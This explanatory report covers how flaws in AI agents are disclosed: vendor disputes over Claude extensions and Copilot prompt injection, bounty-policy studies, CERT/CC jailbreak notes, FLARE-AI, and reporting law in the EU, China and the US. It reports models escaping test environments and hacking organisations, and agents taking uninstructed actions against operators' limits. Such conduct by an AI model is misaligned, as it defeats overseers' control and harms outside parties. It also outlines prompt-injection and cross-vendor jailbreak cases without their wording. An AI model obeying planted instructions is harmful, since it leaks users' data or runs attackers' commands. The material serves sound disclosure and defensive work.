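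LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes the flaw as a failure of trust boundaries. The extensions run with full system privileges and no sandbox, and the assistant can pass material from a low-risk source to a high-risk tool without the user's knowledge or consent. LayerX researcher Roy Paz complained that users must grant AI products deep access for them to be useful, but AI companies disclaim responsibility when that access causes harm.

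The user allowed the assistant to read the calendar and run commands, but probably never meant to let everyone who can send an invitation run commands too. David C of the NCSC proposed that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. By that standard, this is a design flaw that Anthropic could limit in ordinary code. Anthropic's reply is stronger on severity. The maximum score is meant for attacks that need no help from the user, and here the user had to install two tools, waive the confirmation step and make a loosely worded request. Because the user waived confirmation, it is also harder to argue that the flaw is an insecure default.

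Anthropic takes a similar view of Claude Code. Users can turn on a mode that lets it edit files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Under Anthropic's policy, the user who turned on the mode is responsible if that happens.

The other dispute, in 2025, concerned GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. The security company Tenable reported that an attacker could put instructions for the assistant in a file name. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft replied that this was not a security issue because it should be handled by Workspace Trust, a feature that lets programmers mark a folder as safe or unsafe. Tenable published an advisory anyway. Microsoft's position is consistent, since a folder marked as safe can do a lot of damage even without an AI assistant. But programmers often trust a folder so that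 their tools will work, without reading every file name in it.

Tenable first contacted GitHub on 9 July. GitHub insisted on reports through the bounty platform HackerOne, which Tenable said it was unable to use. Four weeks later, Tenable noticed that the assistant's code had become public and that its security instructions directed reports to Microsoft. Microsoft opened a case the same day.

In both disputes the company based its argument on a choice the user had made earlier. This argument is stronger when the user is a programmer than when the user is a consumer. Somebody who installs an agent to manage a calendar will probably click through several permission screens without working out what the permissions allow in combination.

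### The study of 264 AI vendors

The large AI companies at least publish rules that are open to dispute. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how typical that is. The three University of Edinburgh researchers took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched bounty platforms, the companies' websites and the standard files in which websites give security contacts, and found 168 policies or other documents on reporting. They then sorted the passages on AI by topic. Two of them did this independently for a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed.

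Of the vendors, 36% had no channel for reports, 40% paid bounties, and the rest accepted reports without payment or gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks.

When policies did address particular problems, acceptance depended heavily on how they described them. Prompt injection was in scope in ten of 14 mentions (71%) and jailbreaks in three of 11 (27%), though both samples are very small. Problems defined by their effect, such as access to another customer's data, were in scope 91% of the time. The great majority of vendors' policies did not make clear whether a report of prompt injection would be welcome.

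Vendors that excluded AI problems most often said that the model was behaving as expected or that nobody had shown a real security impact. Five said that others could not reproduce the failures, and two said that no patch was possible. The paper's title comes from Google's earlier rules, which excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session.

The researchers divided the vendors into three profiles:

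- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) state which AI problems they accept or where to send them. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are among the nine most active, which also explain their decisions and help testers.
- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) accept security reports but have not updated their policies for AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) either have no channel, which is true of 96 of them, or explicitly refuse reports about AI.

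A company whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still fix them. The company behind the programming tool Cursor has such a policy, and it has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. The restrictive group also includes both companies that refuse reports of AI flaws and start-ups that never set up a security address and have taken no position on AI. The result is much the same for someone who finds a flaw, because these start-ups give them nobody to write to.

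Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI among eight proactive vendors that sent AI problems to a separate channel without a reward. That is now out of date for agents, because OpenAI's safety bounty pays for some prompt injections. The study's data end in August 2025, before that bounty and Google's new programme. The figures for smaller vendors may also have changed, but the sample probably made the industry look better than it was at the time. The researchers chose companies prominent enough for Gartner to list, and their preliminary look at smaller firms that build on other companies' models suggested that these firms had not yet addressed AI flaws in their policies.

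## CERT/CC, FLARE-AI and flaws shared by several models

A single weakness can affect AI models from many companies. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a note on two jailbreaks that worked on most of the popular chat services with almost identical wording. The note lists eight services that the first jailbreak affected, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and seven that the second affected.

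No single company is responsible for warning the others about a flaw that several models share. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. An agreement among the largest developers would not cover the small firms that build agents on their models.

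Sometimes the person who finds a flaw can't warn the other affected companies either. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that make their models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant may then tell a second company that the jailbreak also works on its model. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks explicitly allows this.

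### CERT/CC as the go-between

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of flaws among software suppliers since 1988. Someone who finds a flaw sends it one report. Its staff check the report, contact the affected suppliers and try to agree on a publication date. They then publish a vulnerability note, which describes the flaw and lists when they notified each supplier and how the supplier replied. Suppliers still have to write the fixes, but none of them can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

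CERT/CC's main contribution is a view across the industry. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the university's AI Security Incident Response Team, explains that someone who reports a flaw may spot it in one model but will not check every other supplier for the same weakness. Her team and CERT/CC can do so and can also issue CVE IDs.

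CERT/CC's interest in AI flaws predates the current agents. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues explored what would happen if machine-learning flaws had identifiers, then still a thought experiment. The university decided in summer 2023 that AI needed its own response team, and McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented the first lessons from running it the following year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. In 2024, Householder and colleagues also published lessons from coordinating machine-learning flaws.

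Coordination is harder for AI partly because, as Longpre and colleagues note, models have no sharp line between exploited and unexploited states. A coordinator working with eight suppliers also has to deal with the usual problems of identifying versions and reproducing failures for each one.

### How suppliers responded

DeepSeek is the only vendor with a statement on record about the April 2025 note. CERT/CC notified DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, 17 days before publication. DeepSeek called the first problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability". Its entry for that jailbreak reads "not affected", although the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The other six vendors are listed as "unknown". Microsoft has no entry, although Copilot is also listed as affected.

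Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC writes that various suppliers had provided statements and changed their services. Some may have replied without agreeing to publication. Either way, a user of one of the eight services cannot tell from the note whether that service was fixed. The note has no CVE ID, but CERT/CC assigned it its own number, VU#667211, so people at least have a common name for the problem. This partly avoids the dispute over whether a jailbreak qualifies for a CVE ID.

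CERT/CC had received a better response a few months earlier to a note about a single supplier. It told OpenAI about another jailbreak on 16 December 2024, and by the end of January Cullen, who also wrote the April note, had reported that OpenAI had mitigated it and quoted a spokesperson. It would not be surprising if companies responded less when they share responsibility for a flaw, but two notes are not enough to show that they do.

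The more recent work of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) includes agents. Its note *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes a flaw in a framework that developers use to build agents. The framework's filter for dangerous commands was inadequate, so an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent run commands on the computer. CERT/CC notified the supplier, ModelScope, on 15 January. By 2 March it had received neither a statement nor a patch, and it published the note anyway, listing the flaw as CVE-2026-2256.

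This is an application-level flaw, so ModelScope could have fixed it with an update. Without one, CERT/CC could only advise users to sandbox the framework, limit its permissions, and use it only where they can trust or check what the agent reads, which rules out an ordinary mailbox.

Suppliers sometimes all respond to a shared flaw. A September 2026 entry in PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* describes a flaw that let any installed browser extension send commands to five browser agents, including those in Chrome and Edge. All five suppliers fixed it and paid bounties. The flaw was apparently in how the browsers connected extensions to the agent. Developers can correct that in code, which probably made agreement easier than it would be for a jailbreak.

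### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, the largest group, while nine came from AI developers, two from CERT/CC and one each from CISA and MITRE. Two people from CERT at Carnegie Mellon and one from Google co-wrote the study, so it is not fully independent of the organisations it surveyed.

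Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database let reporters stay anonymous. Nine provide a route to public disclosure. Eight, including the security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, coordinate with other organisations. However, the researchers counted any system whose operators have a process for sharing reports, and they found little sign that AI companies share reports with competitors. Probably fewer than eight would therefore pass on a flaw shared by several models.

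The forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The table compares the companies' security forms with those of CERT/CC and CISA. It gives the number of fields as a range where some questions appear only after certain answers.

| Form | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
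| OpenAI (security) | OpenAI's own | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's own | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Google's own | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

The two public bodies ask for much more, partly because they accept reports on any system and can't assume that they know the product. CERT/CC's form has more than twice as many fields as Google's but covers only one more of the study's categories of information, 13 compared with 12. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, which recipients said they need to know to decide what to handle first.

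The comparison is a little unfair to CISA. The researchers chose its incident form, which is mainly for organisations that have been attacked, rather than a form for reporting flaws in another company's product. They also looked at it in July 2025, more than a year before CISA opened its new vulnerability platform.

Developers told the researchers that to investigate a flaw, they need to know the model's name and version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Claude, for instance, is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most forms ask only for the model's name. This is a particular problem for agents, because the program around the model matters too.

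Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Changing the length of a reporting form would not help researchers who are unaware of these channels.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

The researchers' answer is an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, that accepts any flaw or incident in any AI system. Reporters do not have to know whether they have found a "vulnerability". They first answer three yes-or-no questions:

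- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the form uses the other two answers to sort the report into one of four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use but that has not yet hurt anyone, while a hazard does not require an attacker.

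The type determines which questions follow. Six fields are required, and reporters with time can fill in up to 30. The form includes explanations of technical terms, an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model, and separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society. The researchers added the separate ratings after academics pointed out that subtle misinformation may look minor to one user but be serious at scale.

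FLARE-AI then produces a file that people and computers can read. For prompt injection, which the researchers class with traditional security vulnerabilities, the file includes the information a CVE record needs, such as the type of flaw and the effect on confidentiality. This makes it easier to request a CVE number, but the CNA still decides whether to assign one.

In the last step, the form suggests recipients based on the report, such as the model's developer, CERT/CC and public incident databases. The reporter can send the report to any or all of them at once, or download the file without sending it.

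### One weakness and seven companies

Suppose a finder discovers that a certain sentence in an email makes four different mail agents forward private messages to the email's sender. Two of the agents use the same model and the other two each use a model from a different company, so the flaw involves four companies that sell agents and three that train models. The attack works in 12 of 40 attempts on the finder's own test account.

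Because companies now take reports through separate channels, the finder would probably start with the company whose agent they use. That company would remove the agent's permission to send mail while it reads strangers' messages, pay a bounty and close the case, leaving the other three agents vulnerable. A more conscientious finder would look for six more contacts, each with different rules. One company might dismiss the report as model behaviour. OpenAI's safety bounty would not cover the attack because it works less than half the time, and a start-up might have no address for reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

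The finder could also send a single report to CERT/CC, which already does much of what FLARE-AI is meant to do. The finder would need to know about CERT/CC, fill in 13 required fields and have some knowledge of how security people describe flaws.

In FLARE-AI, the finder answers that nobody has been harmed yet, that an attacker could use the flaw, and that it involves no abuse material, so the form classifies it as a vulnerability. The finder names the affected agents and models, describes the effect and gives the success rate. Longpre and Appel had recommended including the success rate in reports because it helps recipients judge a flaw that does not appear every time. If every recipient were connected, one click would send the report to the larger companies and CERT/CC. CERT/CC's staff would then review it and look for other affected suppliers.

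CERT/CC's role matters because automatic routing only reaches companies connected to the systems the finder named. If a fifth agent uses one of the three models, the finder may not know it exists. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through such dependencies for future development, although they are common in consumer agents, so for now someone still has to work out which companies use which models.

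### More reports, more copies and no duty to reply

A bad report causes more work when it is easy to send to twelve organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog found AI had invented 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository, and that they had still reached the US government's database. If someone sent a similar fake through FLARE-AI, a dozen teams could each spend an afternoon disproving it.

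Longpre and colleagues expect early sorting and standard fields to save recipients time, but they have not yet measured this. Security researchers they consulted warned that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning. The study does not list this among its main design changes. Standard fields also do little against fabricated reports, since a language model can fill in 30 fields more easily than a person can.

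Sharing details before a fix exists is even riskier. In the April 2025 case, almost the same wording worked on every affected service, so a leak from any one recipient would have exposed every service. The researchers acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, but say that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and that reporters control who receives them. They also plan to send the full technical details to developers and only the public information to incident databases.

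This protects against theft from FLARE-AI better than against leaks from recipients, each of whom keeps a copy. The study is also not entirely clear about storage, because its technical appendix describes ways for recipients to retrieve reports and export them in bulk, which would require somebody to keep them. Reporters can state when they intend to publish, but the form does not bind recipients to an embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party clearinghouse that would notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix.

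For a serious flaw without a fix, it seems safer to send the report to CERT/CC alone and let its staff contact the suppliers. They can reject a false report once, instead of leaving it to twelve teams, and limit who sees the details of a real one. However, CERT/CC then has to do more of the work. FLARE-AI lets reporters choose CERT/CC alone, but it preselects the suggested recipients, and a reporter in a hurry will probably leave them all selected.

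None of these arrangements requires a company to act. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several leading developers, but they still dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and do not guarantee a fix. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Companies may have a reason to stay silent, since a documented warning could later help somebody sue them for negligence.

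The researchers describe FLARE-AI as a coordination tool, not a way to meet the legal reporting duties that some governments impose separately. Companies are probably more willing to join because it is voluntary, but this leaves publication as the main way to put pressure on them. CERT/CC used publication this way against ModelScope, whose users at least learned that they needed a sandbox. When a jailbreak or prompt injection has no fix, publishing the details may help attackers more than users, so the threat of publication gives a coordinator less leverage.

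### A demo with a few recipients

FLARE-AI was released as a working demo on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and that they were still building the other connections. Carnegie Mellon University says FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC's VINCE platform, among other routes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in the consultation, but that does not mean their security teams accept reports through the form. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to engage.

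There seem to be no published figures on how many people have used FLARE-AI or whether any report has led to a fix. In the study's user tests, researchers filed flaws they had already found. This helped to remove confusing questions but could not show whether recipients respond faster. The finder with the forwarded mail could now use the form to prepare a clear report, but would still have to email it to most of the seven companies.

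Carnegie Mellon University also suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become part of the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that recent US federal initiatives have called for. Experts considered the promises of Gold Eagle, the government's programme, overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). That help would be useful for the MS-Agent flaw if ModelScope released a patch, but much less useful for a jailbreak shared by eight services.

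## Reporting to governments in the EU, China and the United States

CERT/CC and FLARE-AI can pass a report to a company but, unlike some governments, cannot make the company tell anyone else. Suppliers that market software in the European Union now have to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in it. Suppliers in China have had to report flaws to the industry ministry since 2021, whether or not anyone has exploited them. In the United States, three federal agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents act without authorisation.

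### Vulnerability reports and incident reports

A vulnerability report describes a weakness that somebody could exploit, while an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. A researcher who uses a test account to show that a planted email makes an agent forward private messages has a vulnerability to report, but no incident. A user who discovers that their mail has gone to a stranger has an incident to report, but may not know which weakness caused it or whether anyone attacked them.

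It makes sense to keep a vulnerability report secret until there is a fix, but secrecy is harder to defend for an incident report, because the people affected may need to change passwords or warn their contacts.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, uses "incident reporting" more narrowly, to mean formal notification to a designated government body. It uses "information sharing" to mean the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. By these definitions, most of CERT/CC's work with suppliers is closer to information sharing.

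### The EU's 24-hour deadline

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty took effect as scheduled on 11 September 2026. *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirms this and adds that the reporting platform opened the same day.

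Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it leads or could lead to malicious code running.

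| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers file all of these reports on a single website that ENISA runs. They address each report to one national CSIRT (computer security incident response team, the EU's usual term for a CERT), and ENISA normally receives it at the same time. A company reports to the CSIRT of the country where it makes most of its decisions about product security. If it has no EU establishment, it uses the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, those of its importers and distributors, and finally the country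 where it has the most users. A Californian start-up that offers its agent only as a download might well have to report to the country with the most users. ENISA warns that a report sent to the wrong team may be invalid, in which case the company has to file it again.

The CSIRT forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available, and gives the authorities that enforce the Act the information they need. It can delay forwarding on security grounds, for example while a flaw is going through coordinated disclosure. In particularly exceptional circumstances, ENISA receives only an outline at first.

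The manufacturer must also tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw or incident and any steps they can take. If the manufacturer is slow to do so, the CSIRT may tell them itself. This may be the most useful part of the Act for people who use consumer agents. OpenAI's CVE policy leaves most server-side issues without a public record, but if attackers exploited one in a product the Act covers, OpenAI would now have to tell the affected users.

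After a fix, ENISA adds publicly known flaws to the European vulnerability database if the manufacturer agrees. As a CVE Numbering Authority, it can also help to assign a CVE number. It must write a report on trends every two years, with the first due by September 2028. If ENISA counts agents separately, these reports could provide better figures on attacks against agents than CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws does.

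### Flaws without a fix or without evidence

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw can meet this definition without a CVE number or an available fix, so a prompt-level weakness that could never enter CISA's catalogue may still be reportable in Europe.

The final report requirement suits such a weakness less well. The 14-day period starts when a corrective or mitigating measure is available, so it never starts for a flaw that has neither. A supplier can usually block at least one route from planted text to harm, which would count as mitigation. The supplier could then file its final report and close the case, even though the model still follows planted instructions as often as before.

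A bigger weakness is that manufacturers have to report exploitation only when they have reliable evidence of it. A hijacked agent's activity looks like its owner's, so a manufacturer may truthfully have nothing to report, and one that keeps few logs will have less to report than one that investigates carefully. The duty to report severe incidents helps a little because it does not depend on proof of an attacker. The manufacturer only has to state in its early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. Read literally, the duty might even cover an agent sending private mail to the wrong person by mistake.

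Most jailbreaks probably fall outside the duty. Someone who jailbreaks a model on their own computer owns the system, so they have the owner's permission.

Reporting a flaw that nobody has exploited remains voluntary. Under the Act, anyone may report one to a CSIRT or ENISA, and doing so cannot create new obligations for them. But little has changed for outside researchers, because ENISA's platform does not accept voluntary reports yet and the agency tells people who are not manufacturers to contact a national CSIRT directly.

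The reporting duty applies regardless of when the manufacturer put a product on the market and continues after support ends, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. That suits agents, since people may keep using an unsupported one as long as it works. Manufacturers do not have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September. The authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

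### Phone apps, hosted agents and OpenClaw

Whether the Act covers an agent depends largely on where its software runs. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026. Under the guidance, an app that a user installs on a phone is a product covered by the Act, as is a browser extension, but a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functionality of such a product. The guidance is not binding, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* describes it as approved but awaiting formal adoption.

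The Act therefore covers a mail agent on a phone. It also covers the supplier's servers if the app needs them for one of its functions and the supplier developed the software on them or is responsible for it. If the app sends each message to a model that the supplier trained and runs, the Act probably covers everything from the app to the model.

Many suppliers rent their model from another company, and the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The app is still a covered product, so its manufacturer would have to report an attack on it. The company that runs the model might have no duty to report it, although only that company can retrain the model. Under the guidance, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product, but it must always handle the flaw and tell whoever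 maintains the component. It isn't clear that a rented model counts as a component, since components under the Act are software or hardware that somebody integrates into a system.

The Act generally does not cover a hosted agent that people use only in a browser, although the user's mailbox is just as exposed as it would be with an app. This exclusion may matter less in practice, because companies that offer an agent on a website often offer an app too. If both rely on the same servers, the company would probably have to report a flaw in those servers because of the app. Larger cloud companies also have duties under the NIS2 Directive, a separate EU law on the security of organisations and their networks.

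AI browsers are easier to place. They are programs that people install, so they should be covered in the same way as phone apps.

The Act is hardest to apply to open-source agents, because it covers only software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), free open-source software generally does not count as commercial. It can count if the developer uses it to earn money from other products or services, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes other than those such as security and compatibility. Asking for donations usually does not make it commercial. Code contributors who do not control the releases have no responsibility under the Act.

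OpenClaw is free, so its maintainers probably have no duty to report under these rules at present. If the planned foundation takes over, it might become an "open-source software steward", a legal person that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards will have to report from 11 December 2027, to the extent that they are involved in development, but the authorities can't fine them. A company that markets its own installable version of OpenClaw in the EU is already a manufacturer and has the full duty to report. The same attack could therefore require a report if it affected that company's customers, but not if it affected someone who downloaded the original.

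Most hobbyists who publish free skills are outside the Act as well. The authors of malicious skills would not report themselves in any case.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty that starts with harm instead of a flaw. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
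- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Two groups have to report such incidents. One is providers of high-risk systems, which must tell the authorities of the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days and sooner in the most serious cases. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, which would cover the recruiter's program in David C's example. An ordinary mail assistant is not on the list. The EU has moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems.

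The second group is companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty could apply to incidents involving a consumer agent built on one of these models. A leak of thousands of mailboxes might well count as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. A leak of a single mailbox is less certain to count.

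The AI Act's reporting rules leave out flaws that have not yet caused serious harm, and most consumer agents built on smaller models. The Cyber Resilience Act covers some of those agents, but not most browser-only services or non-commercial software. An exploited flaw in a start-up's browser-based mail agent could therefore be covered by neither law. If the flaw leaks personal data, the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, may still apply, because it requires organisations to report many such leaks within 72 hours. Orrick notes that the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties overlap with those of the GDPR and NIS2, so a company may have to report a serious leak more than once.

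### China's two-day rule

Suppliers of network products in China must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, even if no one has used it in an attack. The requirement comes from rules that the ministry and two other authorities issued in July 2021, which took effect that September and cover both hardware and software. A report must include the product's name and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, and its likely harm and reach. The supplier must also repair the flaw promptly and tell users if they need to do something, such as install an update.

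The reports go to the ministry's NVDB platform, which passes information to CNCERT and to a centre under the Ministry of Public Security. The 2021 rules have no separate channel for AI products, so a supplier would report a flaw in an agent to the same platform. The NVDB does deal with agents and has issued guidelines for OpenClaw users.

People outside the supplier who find a vulnerability do not have to report it to the ministry, although the rules encourage it. In general, they may not publish details before the supplier has a fix, or give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the supplier. A researcher in Shanghai who found the same weakness in four companies' mail agents could apparently write to each company, even a foreign one, but sending a single report to CERT/CC in Pittsburgh would seem to break the restriction on sharing details abroad.

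The main criticism is that the state learns of flaws before users can protect themselves, and that its intelligence services may exploit them. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argued that reports to the ministry can reach the Ministry of State Security through other bodies with access to them. Microsoft suggested in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of unpatched flaws probably reflected the new rules. This evidence is indirect, because neither report shows that hackers learned of a particular flaw as a result of its supplier reporting it.

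The concern is still reasonable, and it may be more serious for agents than for ordinary software. A stolen report about a missing login check loses most of its value once users have updated, but one containing a sentence that reliably misleads a model could stay useful for much longer, because there may be no update that removes the weakness.

European governments also receive early reports about flaws that suppliers have not fixed, but attackers are already using those flaws and would learn less from the reports. The 72-hour notification needs to give only general information about the product, the flaw and the method of attack. China, by contrast, collects technical details of flaws that perhaps nobody outside the company knows about.

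### Control incidents in the United States

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. They might therefore be relevant to a company that sells a mail assistant, but not to a person who installs one at home.

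The practices focus on the "control incident", in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting a task or keeping people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile source told the agent to act. A footnote gives prompt injection as an example of an instructed action, which the agencies do not treat as the primary cause of a control incident.

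In another footnote, the agencies distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. An agent's unauthorised payment may be a control incident without any breach of computer security.

The distinction makes sense for laboratories, because engineers who want to know whether a model oversteps its limits by itself should not mix those cases with ones where an outsider misled it. It works less well in the first hours after a leak. Suppose two agents each send a private email to a stranger, one because of a sentence an outsider planted and the other by its own mistake. Only the second is a control incident, but the two look the same from outside, so a company might have to finish its investigation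 before it knew which procedure to follow.

Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Companies are not legally required to follow any of them.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels through which third parties can report incidents. But a firm whose network an agent has entered cannot make the company responsible do either, and may not know about the intrusion unless that company chooses to tell it.

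NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunction, so its scope includes prompt injection. The remaining tasks it lists include dividing responsibilities more clearly among model developers, deployers and users, and updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response.

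### One leaked mailbox

Suppose an email agent on a woman's phone in Spain reads a planted message and sends 200 private emails to a stranger. The agent's supplier trained the model itself and makes its security decisions in Dublin. At nine on Monday morning, the supplier receives reliable evidence of the attack.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the supplier must send an early warning to the Irish CSIRT and ENISA by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. If on Friday it removes the agent's permission to send mail while reading strangers' messages, its final report is due within 14 days of that change. It must also tell the woman what happened and what she can do. The AI Act probably adds no further requirements unless the model is among the most capable and the leak counts as a serious incident.

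A supplier of the same app in China would have until Wednesday morning to report the flaw to the industry ministry. The same deadline would apply even if a researcher had found the flaw on a test account and nobody had lost any mail. The supplier could argue that a model's tendency to follow planted text is not a vulnerability in a network product, and the 2021 rules do not settle whether it is. That argument would be weaker here because the supplier could change the agent's mail-sending permission in code.

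The American practices would not call for any specific steps, because an attacker directed the agent's action. The leak would still be a cybersecurity incident by NIST's definition, and laws such as the states' data breach rules might require the supplier to notify people.

| Event | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules | US practices of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes mail through a commercial phone agent | Supplier reports to the national CSIRT and ENISA, and tells affected users | Supplier reports to the industry ministry within two days | Not a control incident |
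| Same attack on a browser-only agent | Generally no duty | Unclear for a purely hosted service | Not a control incident |
| Same attack on a free, non-commercial open-source agent | Generally no duty; stewards report from December 2027 | Depends on whether there is a supplier in China | Not a control incident |
| Researcher shows the flaw on a test account | Voluntary | Supplier reports within two days | Not a control incident |
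| Agent leaks mail by mistake, with no attacker | Possibly a severe incident | Only if a vulnerability is involved | Control incident if significant and against the operator's limits; reporting is voluntary |

Friends, a doctor and an employer wrote many of the 200 emails. None of these people use the agent, so the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement that the supplier inform users of its product does not cover them. If the woman does not tell them about the leak, they may hear of it only if data protection law obliges somebody to notify them.
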